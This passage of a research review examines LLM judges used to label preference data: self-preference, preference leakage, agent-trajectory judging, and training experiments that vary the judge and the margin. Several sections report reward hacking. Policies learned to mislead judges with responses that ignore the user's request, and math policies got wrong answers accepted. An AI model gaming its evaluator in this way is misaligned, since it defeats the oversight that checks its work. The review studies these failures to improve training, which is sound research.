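| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Of the 20 improvements, only Claude's two large gains and Flash's gain from the full combination remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A rubric alone barely helped any judge. Reasoning was the safest single change, and on LLMBar it raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%.

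Biases can persist even when agreement rises. Reasoning reduced the markdown preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, so most of it remained. None of the methods consistently reduced length bias.

### Self-preference and real quality

A judge shows self-preference if it favors its own answers beyond what their quality justifies. Counting how often the judge picks its own answer over another model's does not isolate this bias, because a strong model should win often. Let $\delta$ be how much better the judge's answer truly is than the other model's, and $b$ the bonus the judge gives its own answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, the judge's win rate for its own answers is the average of $\sigma(\delta + b)$, so a high rate can come from either $\delta$ or $b$.

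Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract an estimate of what an unbiased judge would say:

$$\text{self-preference} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big].$$

They estimate the second term with a panel of three other models. In one comparison of answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen's win rate was 52.3% when Qwen judged, 50.0% when Llama judged, and 54.5% when the panel judged. By the panel's standard, Qwen slightly underrated itself. Without the panel's figure, the gap between Qwen's and Llama's judgments would look like self-preference by one of them.

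On 100 pairs, the panel gave one model a 66% win rate and human annotators gave it 63%, but the panel and the humans agreed on only 74 of the pairs. The win rates were close because most of the disagreements canceled out. A panel like this can be accurate enough to estimate a bias and still mislabel many training pairs.

Chen and colleagues found far more self-preference in small judges, with a score of 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 for one with 14 billion. Their measure may exaggerate this difference, because the opponent was again the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which should beat the smallest Qwen nearly every time. If the panel gave the small model 8% of the wins, a judge that picked at random would give it 50% and score 42 points without any preference for itself. In 2026, Roytburg and colleagues attributed almost 90% of measured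 self-preference to this kind of uncertainty in the judge.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by drawing every selection from the same prewritten sentences. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200. The models had recognizably different tastes. All ten then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, without knowing which model had made them.

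Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the harshness of each judge. Without the two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the adjusted average self-preference was 0.003 points. With all ten judges, it was 0.18 points, but the effect was not significant in a model that let it vary between judges.

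This is good evidence that judges do not share a general bias toward their own choices. It is weaker evidence about ordinary text, because the experiment removed style, and a judge might favor its own answers because their style is familiar. Chen and colleagues found signs of this effect: when another model rewrote both answers in the same style, the self-preference score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

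In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Each judge had rated these selections about equally when no source was given. The "own" label raised scores by about 0.4 points on the 7-point scale compared with the "other" label, whether or not it was true, and all ten judges showed the effect. A developer can avoid this bias by not telling the judge who wrote an answer.

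### Preference leakage

Hiding a response's author from the judge does not help if the policy has learned to write like the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favor student models trained on data from a model related to the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

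The leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate across both teachers. If GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this excess for the two students. Because both teachers judge the same answers, a difference in quality between the students cannot produce a high score by itself.

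With Mistral 7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. In a symmetric case, each judge would give its own student about 62% of the wins, and the other judge would give that student 38%. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero doesn't rule out bias, because two judges with the same preferences would give each student the same share of wins even if those preferences had little to do with quality.

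Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data, and how the student learned from it:

| Relation between judge and data source | Training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | supervised fine-tuning | 23.6% |
| Source had itself learned from the judge's answers | supervised fine-tuning | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% |
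| Same family, different series | supervised fine-tuning | 2.8% |
| Same model | DPO on the model's preferences | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to the procedure in this report. There, the students first learned from human-written answers, and the large models only chose between two sampled responses. The score was less than a quarter of that for fine-tuning on the large models' own text. This makes sense, since a choice between two texts conveys much less about the judge's style than thousands of its answers do. Li and colleagues tested DPO with only one student model and one pair of judges, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

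Recipes that fine-tune on a model's answers and then use that model as the judge, as LLM-jp-4 largely does, combine both routes. The effect on the preference pairs may still be small if all four responses come from the same policy, because they share most of the inherited style and any bonus the judge gives equally to both responses in a pair cancels out. Leakage matters more when the responses come from different models, as in UltraFeedback, or when the same judge compares the finished policy with its competitors.

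Li and colleagues found that the judges favored their own students' answers even though, when asked to identify those answers, they performed at about chance level or below. A small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so their answers did differ detectably. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%.

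Li and colleagues also tested corrections on human-labeled pairs that included answers from students of GPT-4. Before any correction, GPT-4 wrongly favored those students more often than it wrongly rejected them, by 17.8 percentage points. The gap was 18.3 points after a change to the prompt and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set reduced it the most, to 7.3 points, but required extra data, as debiased DPO does.

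### Judging multi-step trajectories

An agent's trajectory can contain dozens of tool calls, and a judge has to check whether the final answer matches what the tools returned. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a benchmark of 1,171 trajectory pairs for this purpose. It covers planning, recovery from tool errors, refusal of unsafe requests and tasks for which the available tools are no use. Their labeling procedure is also a usable recipe for training data:

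1. Three judges score each trajectory from 1 to 5, using a rubric for that type of task. In the planning rubric, inventing a tool result means a score of 1 however good the rest is.
2. The median becomes the trajectory's score.
3. A separate review takes place if the three scores span two points or more, if the judges disagree about a critical fault, or if the candidates tie. Cases that remain unclear are dropped.
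4. The remaining trajectories form pairs, some with a gap of one point and others with a larger one.
5. A judge compares the two members of each pair directly, and the pair stays only if this verdict agrees with the scores.

The review in step 3 compensates for a weakness of the median. If two judges give a trajectory 5 and 4 and the third gives it 1 for an invented result, the median is 4, which doesn't reflect the fault. The four-point spread, however, sends the trajectory to review. This safeguard works less well if the judges tend to miss the same faults. The paper's list of models names only two for the judging stages, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, so at least two of the three scores may have come from the same model.

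In a human audit, two annotators independently chose the better trajectory in 291 of the pairs. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. People can therefore apply the rubrics consistently, but these figures don't measure how often the annotators agreed with the judges' labels, which a developer copying the recipe would most want to know.

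Wang and colleagues then tested other judges on the finished benchmark, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Qwen-Plus had the best average accuracy, at 70.0%. GPT-5 averaged 68.5%, but its results ranged from 84.8% on refusals to 45.8% on the hardest multi-turn plans. Accuracy fell sharply on the longest trajectories, and several judges did worse than chance once the input exceeded 32,000 tokens. A pairwise judge reads two trajectories at once, so it reaches that length sooner than a judge that scores them separately.

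Wang and colleagues found that when no tool was needed, judges often preferred an agent that called tools anyway over one that simply answered. They call this "effort bias". Judges also gave credit for retrying a failed call without changing anything. With such a judge, part of the overhead penalty only offsets the judge's reward for wasted calls. The paper does not report how common these errors are, so its findings cannot be used to decide how large the penalty should be.

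More accurate judges made better selections. In a separate tool-use benchmark, an agent produced four trajectories for each task and a judge picked one. Always picking the first trajectory gave a score of 48.7, letting Qwen-Plus pick gave 55.1, and always picking the best would have given 61.5. A small Llama judge, which had scored close to chance on the planning benchmark, did no better than random selection.

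### Unknown biases and the effect of training

All the audits so far test for biases that someone had already thought of. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. A teacher model rewrites the worse answer in a pair to add a feature that might appeal to the judge, while trying to keep the answer wrong. When the judge picks the rewritten answer, it must explain its choice, and the teacher looks for possible biases in the explanation. The system then adds each candidate bias to the wrong answers in a second benchmark, JudgeBench, and keeps the bias if the judge's error rate goes up.

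This process started from seven known biases and found between 14 and 48 more in each of seven small open-weight judges. These included preferences for unusual information and for answers that repeat the source word for word. The rewritten answers raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

The number of biases is less informative than the rise in errors. Any increase in the error rate, however small, counts as confirmation of a candidate bias, so some candidates will pass by chance. The judge with 48 biases was also the weakest, with an error rate of 48.6% before any rewriting, and a bias is hard to interpret in a judge that is almost guessing. Still, given these results, a developer probably could not list and correct for every feature that sways a judge.

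A policy in training carries out a similar search. Each round of DPO makes the features of the chosen answers more common, whether or not anyone has identified them. An audit can't show how common they will become, because it tests the judge on a fixed set of outputs while the policy's outputs keep changing. A judge might be 90% accurate on the policy's current answers and much less accurate on the answers it learns to write later.

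The size of a bias in an audit is also a poor guide to its effect in training. A policy cannot control whether its answer appears first, so with random ordering, even a large position bias adds only noise to the labels. A policy can easily learn to use Markdown, but once every answer uses it, a bias toward Markdown no longer affects which answer the judge chooses. Length has no such limit, so a judge with a modest preference for longer answers could keep rewarding small increases in each round, although this also depends on how much the policy's own samples differ in length. Soumik's pairs differed in length by a factor of 2.8, and four samples from one policy may differ by far less.

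Even a judge's overall agreement with human labels can fail to predict how good a policy trained on its verdicts will be.

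## Training experiments that vary the judge

An experiment that compares judges by the policies trained on their scores needs an evaluator that can detect the judges' errors. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, trained policies on the smaller judges' scores, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies. If a policy's score from the small judge rises while its score from the standard falls, the policy is exploiting errors that the small judge makes and the standard doesn't.

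### How the experiment worked

The standard is the same model that scored the training pairs for LLM-jp-4. It rated responses from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 examples for training the judges. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, of two kinds:

- A non-reasoning judge learned to output only the score.
- A reasoning judge learned to write out its reasoning first. It began by imitating the standard's written reasoning as well as its scores, a step called distillation. It then went through reinforcement learning with the reward $1 - (\hat s - s)^2/81$, where $\hat s$ is the judge's score and $s$ is the standard's, or −1 if the judge gave no valid score.

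The second stage added little judging skill. It mainly cut malformed outputs from 5–10% of the total to below 1%.

Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. Each policy wrote eight responses per prompt. The reward was the judge's expected score, so a judge that gave 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8 produced a reward of 7.4. Using expected scores avoids most of the ties that whole-number scores create. The standard graded each policy on 1,000 new prompts periodically during training.

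### Non-reasoning judges

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually showed severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the standard fell. With larger judges, the scores from the standard peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with the 14-billion-parameter judge. The first was a penalty for drifting from the original policy, the same kind of penalty that β controls in DPO. The policy exploited the judge at all four penalty strengths they tested, from 0.001 to 0.1.

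The second remedy was to give the judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the standard. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with the standard from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100). For the same Qwen3 model before any judge training, agreement rose more, from 41.7 to 60.9. But policies trained with the rubric-guided judge still learned the same kind of reward hacking.

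### Reasoning judges

The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters appeared to solve the problem. Policies trained with them also reached almost the maximum score from their own judge, but this time the standard's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Liu and colleagues inspected 100 examples of the Llama policy's outputs and found that it had learned to mislead judges. Its responses consistently didn't do what the user had asked, yet the standard rated them highly. The standard's instructions already included a warning about responses written to win a high score, and several stronger versions of the warning didn't help.

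The outputs also misled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). From this benchmark alone, it would appear to have caught up with much larger models. The two Qwen policies scored lower, so the outcome also depends on the policy.

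The standard's scores therefore can't show that reasoning judges trained better policies. More plausibly, a small judge trained on the standard's reasoning had copied some of its weaknesses along with its judgment. The standard could catch a policy exploiting errors that only a non-reasoning judge made, but not one exploiting errors that the standard shared with a distilled reasoning judge.

### Agreement did not predict the outcome

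Liu and colleagues also varied how they trained the reasoning judges. They trained some only with reinforcement learning, without distillation. They trained others on shorter reasoning, which the standard generated at low or medium effort. The reasoning averaged 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high.

| Judge | Agreement with the standard | Policy's score from the standard |
|---|---|---|
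| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | fell after a peak |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | failed to reach a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | failed to reach a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | more reward hacking than at medium effort |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | better than at low effort, below high effort |
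| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | high |

A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have picked the 14-billion-parameter model with rubrics, which was one of the judges that failed to sustain the policy's score. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge did sustain it, although its agreement was almost four points lower and less than one point above that of the same model without distillation.

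Like the audits, these agreement figures come from a fixed set of responses. Two judges with the same average agreement can differ completely on the rare responses that a policy learns to exploit.

In the pairwise experiments, an 8-billion-parameter judge compared each response with the others in its group, and the reward was the share of comparisons the response won. The fine-tuned judge without reasoning agreed with the standard on 90.0% of pairs, and the one with reasoning agreed on 94.8%. Training with the non-reasoning judge again led to reward hacking, and the policy trained with the reasoning judge again scored highly by misleading judges. Pairwise training took about six times as long as training with pointwise scores.

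### The opposite ranking in online DPO

In online DPO, the policy writes new responses throughout training, and a judge turns them into preference pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO to compare reasoning and non-reasoning judges on creative writing. The non-reasoning judges performed better.

One experiment used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on votes for Reddit stories, as its standard. The model matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. The researchers used its verdicts to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. The pair was used for training unless the two verdicts cancelled out.

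The reasoning judges agreed with the standard more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak rating from the standard. The average difference was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of direct comparisons. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in five of the eight comparisons, but these intervals don't include the variation between repeated training runs.

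Training a judge for longer could also make it less useful for training a policy. One reasoning judge agreed with the standard on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning without distillation, and the judges that Liu and colleagues trained that way also failed. The standards also differ, since the standard in Liu and colleagues' experiment writes out its reasoning, while the one for creative writing answers directly. In both studies, the winning judge was the kind whose training and format most resembled the standard's, so its errors may also have been the most similar. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility for their own result and say that they can't test it with their data.

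In a check that supports this caution, a different judge from the same model family compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred the story from the non-reasoning judge's policy in 42 pairs, close to an even split. In one setting, the standard rated the non-reasoning judge's policy higher even though 94% of its stories began with the same line. The two studies therefore don't settle whether a judge should reason before it labels training pairs.

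Judge size had a clearer effect. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters gave the best result for a 4-billion-parameter policy, so it can help to use a judge larger than the policy it trains. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

### When the answers can be checked

When math problems have known answers, an experiment doesn't need a judge to serve as the standard of correctness. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies with GRPO on school word problems. The judge received the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the reward came from its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the solution was right. The judges were chat models with no special training, and they answered without reasoning.

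The table gives results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on the same 200 test problems before and after 150 steps of training.

| Judge | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% |

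The judges accepted more answers in every row, but the policy never became more accurate. Many of the errors they accepted were ordinary. The reasoning in one solution was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

Wang also ran the same training with the correct answers, instead of a judge, determining the reward. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 5.4 percentage points, though it had made no clear gain with any of the judges. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy didn't clearly improve even with correct rewards, so its lack of progress under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge can't be attributed to that judge. Its accuracy stayed at about 32% with correct rewards, which suggests that the large falls in the runs that used a judge were due to the judge.

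In this experiment, a test before training did help predict the outcome. Wang measured how often each judge scored a correct solution above a wrong one. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges that did better on this test later accepted fewer additional wrong answers (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Wang's judges ranged from 68% to 89% on the test, whereas most of Liu and colleagues' trained judges were within a few points of each other. A static test may be good enough to reject a poor judge but not to rank several good ones.

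Within each model family, the larger judge gave better results. Across families, size alone was a poor predictor, and the table shows that the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave very different results.

### What carries over to a single round of DPO

Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, as did Wang, and Raychev and colleagues used a form of DPO that keeps collecting new responses. None of the three studies tested the setup used in LLM-jp-4, a single round on a fixed set of pairs, so applying their results to it requires inference.

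The sudden success of the misleading outputs is the result least likely to carry over to a single round of training. It took at least 700 steps, with new responses sampled and scored at every step, so the policy could make an unusual kind of response slightly more common, receive a high score for it and then produce more of it. In a single round, the judge can only choose among the responses sampled at the start. If none of the four responses to any prompt contains the misleading behavior, no label can reward it directly.

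In Raychev and colleagues' runs, unlike LLM-jp-4's, the policy's responses changed while the judge was still scoring them. Their β was also lower (0.02, compared with 0.5 for LLM-jp-4), which lets each pair move the policy much further. The amount of data does not explain the difference between the two cases, since their main runs used about 88,000 prompts, each giving at most one pair, which is fewer than the 154,561 pairs behind the smaller LLM-jp-4 model.

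Ordinary judge errors carry over more easily. If a judge overrates long or heavily formatted responses, some of the first samples will have those features, and the labels will favor them immediately. Using a fixed set of responses doesn't keep the policy within their range either, because DPO trains on the difference between two responses and can move the policy beyond both in the same direction.

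A judge's agreement with a trusted source should also be a better guide in one round of preference training than in reinforcement learning, if the developer measures agreement on the policy's own samples. The judge will label those same samples, so their distribution won't shift after the test. This advantage shrinks with each additional round, as in self-rewarding training, and the experiments with continuous sampling become more relevant.

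A single round also makes it more practical to use a judge that needs a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used as many computers to run their reasoning judge as to train the policy, because every new response needed a score. With a fixed dataset, the developer judges the responses once and can reuse the labels in later training runs.

### Length and formatting after DPO

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured how biases in reward models affect a policy after one pass of DPO. They used about 60,000 prompts, each with five existing responses from the model they were going to train. For each prompt, they paired the responses with the highest and lowest rewards, then trained on these pairs with β = 0.1.

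The table compares three reward models, with 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The first two columns of figures describe the pairs each model produced. The last two show how Gemma-2-9B's answers to the MT-Bench questions changed after training.

| Reward model | Chosen response longer | Chosen response has more bold text | Change in length | Change in bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2B | 55% | 65% | +16% | +43% |
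| FsfairX, 7B | 63% | 67% | +22% | +26% |
| INF, 70B | 51% | 67% | +26% | +33% |

All three made the policy's answers longer and increased its use of bold text. This is direct evidence that one round of DPO is enough for such features to spread. Part of the increase may come from DPO itself, which the comparison can't rule out because it doesn't include a policy trained on random or deliberately balanced labels.

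The size of the bias in the labels did not predict the size of the change. INF picked the longer response only 51% of the time, which is close to even, yet its policy became the most long-winded. The percentage measures how often the chosen response was longer but not by how much, so a few chosen responses that were much longer than the rejected ones could have had this effect. Length may also have increased along with other features that INF rewarded. INF also chose the response with more exclamation marks in 65% of the pairs where the counts differed, but its policy used slightly fewer of them after training.

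Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that DPO can make a trait almost universal if the trait occurs mainly in the policy's better answers. This can happen even when the judge usually prefers the version of an answer without the trait.

A developer should check the labels and also compare the policy's outputs before and after training. Checking the judge on a standard benchmark is not enough. INF scored 97% on RewardBench, compared with 89% for GRM and 87% for FsfairX. But the Gemma policies trained with INF and GRM won almost the same share of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after adjustment for length, 59.0% and 58.8%. The difference was larger for Llama-3-8B, at 40.6% with INF and 37.5% with GRM, although the INF policy had the lowest MT-Bench score of the three.

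Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that edits to a judge's rubric can pass benchmark validation and still shift the behavior of a policy trained with DPO on the judge's labels.

### Pairs judged the same way in both orders

A small DPO experiment shows which errors can remain after a developer drops the pairs on which the judge's verdict depends on the order of the two responses. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) wanted a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write Chinese essays that sounded less machine-made. The model wrote eight essays for each of 32 prompts. GLM-5.3-Flash judged 382 pairs of essays, once in each order, and gave the same verdict both times on 307 of them. Qian held back 67 of these, which left 240 available for training.

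The prompts asked for about 300 characters. In some runs, Qian added a term to the DPO loss that also raises the probability of the chosen essay directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{w}{|y_w|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen essay and $w$ sets the strength of the term.

| Training pairs | $w$ | Median length, characters | Win rate against the original model |
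|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 237 | – |
| 89 | 0 | 151 | 83.3% |
| 240 | 0 | 75 | not tested |
| 90, nearly equal in length | 0 | 121 | not tested |
| 240 | 0.3 | 173 | not tested |
| 240 | 0.1 | 156 | 77.1% |

In the first run, with 89 training pairs, the model won 18 of 24 comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4, and it stopped repeating itself. With 240 pairs, however, its essays shrank to a quarter of the requested length.

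The essays got shorter because the judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs with consistent verdicts. Reversing the order of the essays can't remove such a preference. The first run shortened the essays by more than a third, and the larger run shortened them further. The larger run also had more training steps, 480 instead of 300, so the extra pairs may not be the only reason for the difference.

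Qian had also limited the difference in length within each pair to 100 characters. As with the length rule in LLM-jp-4, the limit didn't control which essay was longer, and the policy's essays still moved well outside their initial length range. Tightening the limit to 30 characters helped but didn't stop the shortening. Qian's explanation is that a more conversational style tends to be briefer, so a judge that rewards the style also rewards brevity. The added term worked better, but at $w = 0.3$ it removed the style improvement as well as the length problem.

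This experiment doesn't show that the order filter improved training, because Qian never trained on the unfiltered pairs. The win rates also come from the same judge that labeled the training data, and the test used only eight prompts.

When a filter drops pairs on which the judge gives conflicting verdicts, using a larger judge may mostly increase how many pairs are kept. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, which compares judges of moral arguments, a judge with 4 billion parameters gave conflicting verdicts on 33.5% of pairs, and one with 31 billion on 10.7%. On the pairs where each was consistent, the two agreed with people about equally often. Out of 1,000 pairs, the filter would keep about 893 with the larger judge and 665 with the smaller one, with roughly the same share of wrong labels.

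A second model can catch errors that the first one makes consistently. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with DPO on several public preference datasets, with and without the pairs whose labels a separate reward model disagreed with. Qian's experiment lacks this comparison. In UltraFeedback, the reward model agreed with about 75% of the labels. Removing the other pairs improved the results on almost all benchmarks for both models, despite leaving less training data.

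Replacing doubtful labels is another option. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a judge's internal activity instead of its written verdict. The paper labels the same pairs with the probe and with the judge's verdicts, then trains a small policy on each set of labels with DPO. The probe's labels produced the better policy in four of five tests and an equally good one in the fifth. Since the judge and the responses were the same, some errors in the verdicts must have arisen after the judge had formed a more accurate internal signal.

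## Training experiments that vary the margin

A researcher can test a margin threshold directly by training the same model several times and changing only the threshold. Tsai and colleagues came close to this in their re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which was published in November 2026 but uses training runs from 2024.

### How DNO builds its pairs

Rosset and colleagues proposed DNO in 2024 for preferences that no single quality score can describe. If answer A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits. DNO looks instead for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. The practical version is a form of iterative DPO. Tsai and colleagues ran three rounds of it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with GPT-4o as the teacher:

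1. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current policy, called the student, and add one written by GPT-4o.
2. Have GPT-4o score all six in one query, from 0 to 6, with one point for each of six criteria such as relevance, correctness and brevity.
3. Treat every response that scores 5 or more as a possible chosen response.
4. Pair each of these with every response that scores at least 2 points lower. If the student's response beats the teacher's, a lead of 1 point is enough, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own responses highly.
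5. Add a sample of pairs from earlier rounds (at most 30% of the previous round's), and train for one pass with DPO at β = 0.1.

Suppose the student's responses score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and the teacher's response scores 5. The 6 beats the 4, both 3s and, under the relaxed rule, the teacher's 5. The student's 5 and the teacher's 5 each beat both 3s. The prompt therefore gives eight pairs, while pairing only the highest score with the lowest would give one or two.

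In the main run, the student's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.7% to 45.3%.

### Why the theory calls for large margins

In DNO, the reward of a response is its expected win rate against the current policy's own responses, so it lies between 0 and 1. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in reward between two responses and $m$ the implicit margin. The exact loss for the pair is

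$$-\sigma(\Delta)\log\sigma(m) \;-\; \sigma(-\Delta)\log\sigma(-m).$$

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term, with a weight of 1. That is a good approximation if $\sigma(\Delta)$ is close to 1, but $\Delta$ cannot exceed 1, so $\sigma(\Delta)$ is at most about 0.73.

The original DNO paper avoids this by multiplying both the rewards and the penalty for deviating from the reference model by a constant $c$. The best policy stays the same, and the weight becomes $\sigma(c\Delta)$. To reach a weight of 0.95, $c\Delta$ must be about 2.9. A pair with a win-rate difference $\Delta$ of 0.5 needs $c$ to be about 6, while a pair with a difference of 0.1 needs about 29. A larger $c$ means a larger β, which requires more data for the same theoretical guarantee. Discarding the close pairs allows a smaller $c$.

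The margin threshold in DNO therefore serves to justify the DPO loss, and the argument would hold even if the judge made no errors. The justification is loose in practice because a 2-point gap on a rubric does not correspond to a known difference in win rate. Tsai and colleagues also kept β at 0.1 throughout, so they did not test the predicted trade-off between β and the margin.

### The sweep from 1 to 5

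Tsai and colleagues then trained the Llama model with five different margins and measured its win rate against GPT-4o. Before this training, its win rate was 31.7% with length control and 35.5% without.

| Minimum margin | Pairs | Mean score, chosen and rejected | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78, 3.70 | 36.6% | 41.2% | 2,978 |
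| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81, 3.39 | 37.7% | 42.9% | 2,931 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79, 2.01 | 39.0% | 43.5% | 2,619 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82, 1.42 | 37.4% | 41.0% | 2,551 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97, 0.92 | 38.1% | 41.9% | 2,542 |

Every margin improved the model, but the results are too close to rank. The raw win rates span 2.6 points, about one standard error for the difference between two such evaluations. That standard error does not include variation between training runs, and Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

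A flat result could mean that the margin doesn't matter, or that two effects canceled out. Under the noise model, a higher threshold should give cleaner labels but fewer of them, and here the number of pairs fell by a factor of 82. An experiment with the same number of pairs at every margin would separate the two effects.

In another sweep in the same paper, the team fixed the margin at 2 and varied the number of student responses per prompt. Going from one response to five raised the number of pairs from 6,733 to 68,524, but the length-controlled win rate was 44.9% with one and 43.9% with five. About ten times as much data made no visible difference, so a loss of data probably didn't hide a large benefit from cleaner labels. These were also single runs, and the mix of pairs changed along with their number.

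The strangest result comes from the run with a margin of 5, which had only 1,815 pairs, or about 57 batches of 32. The paper's standard schedule raises the learning rate over the first 100 batches, so if the sweep used that schedule, the learning rate may never have reached its full value. The model still gained 6.4 points over the untrained model. Either very few clear pairs are enough for most of the gain, or something other than the pairs differs between the sweep and the untrained model.

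The sweep also provides little evidence about close pairs, because it compares wide margins with very wide ones. It had no run without a filter, and because a chosen response had to score at least 5, even the pairs at a margin of 1 had an average gap of 2.1 points. According to Tsai and colleagues, the original DNO team compared a large-margin filter with training on all pairs and found that the filter helped.

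Other choices in the procedure mattered more than the margin. The sweep used its own training scripts, and its run with a margin of 2 scored 6.2 points below a run with the same margin in the main set of ablations. In that main set, leaving out GPT-4o's responses lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6.9 points, and always treating GPT-4o's response as the better one lowered it by 8.7. The raw win rates hardly changed in either case, so these effects depend on the length adjustment. The full procedure produced unusually long responses, averaging 5,324 characters.

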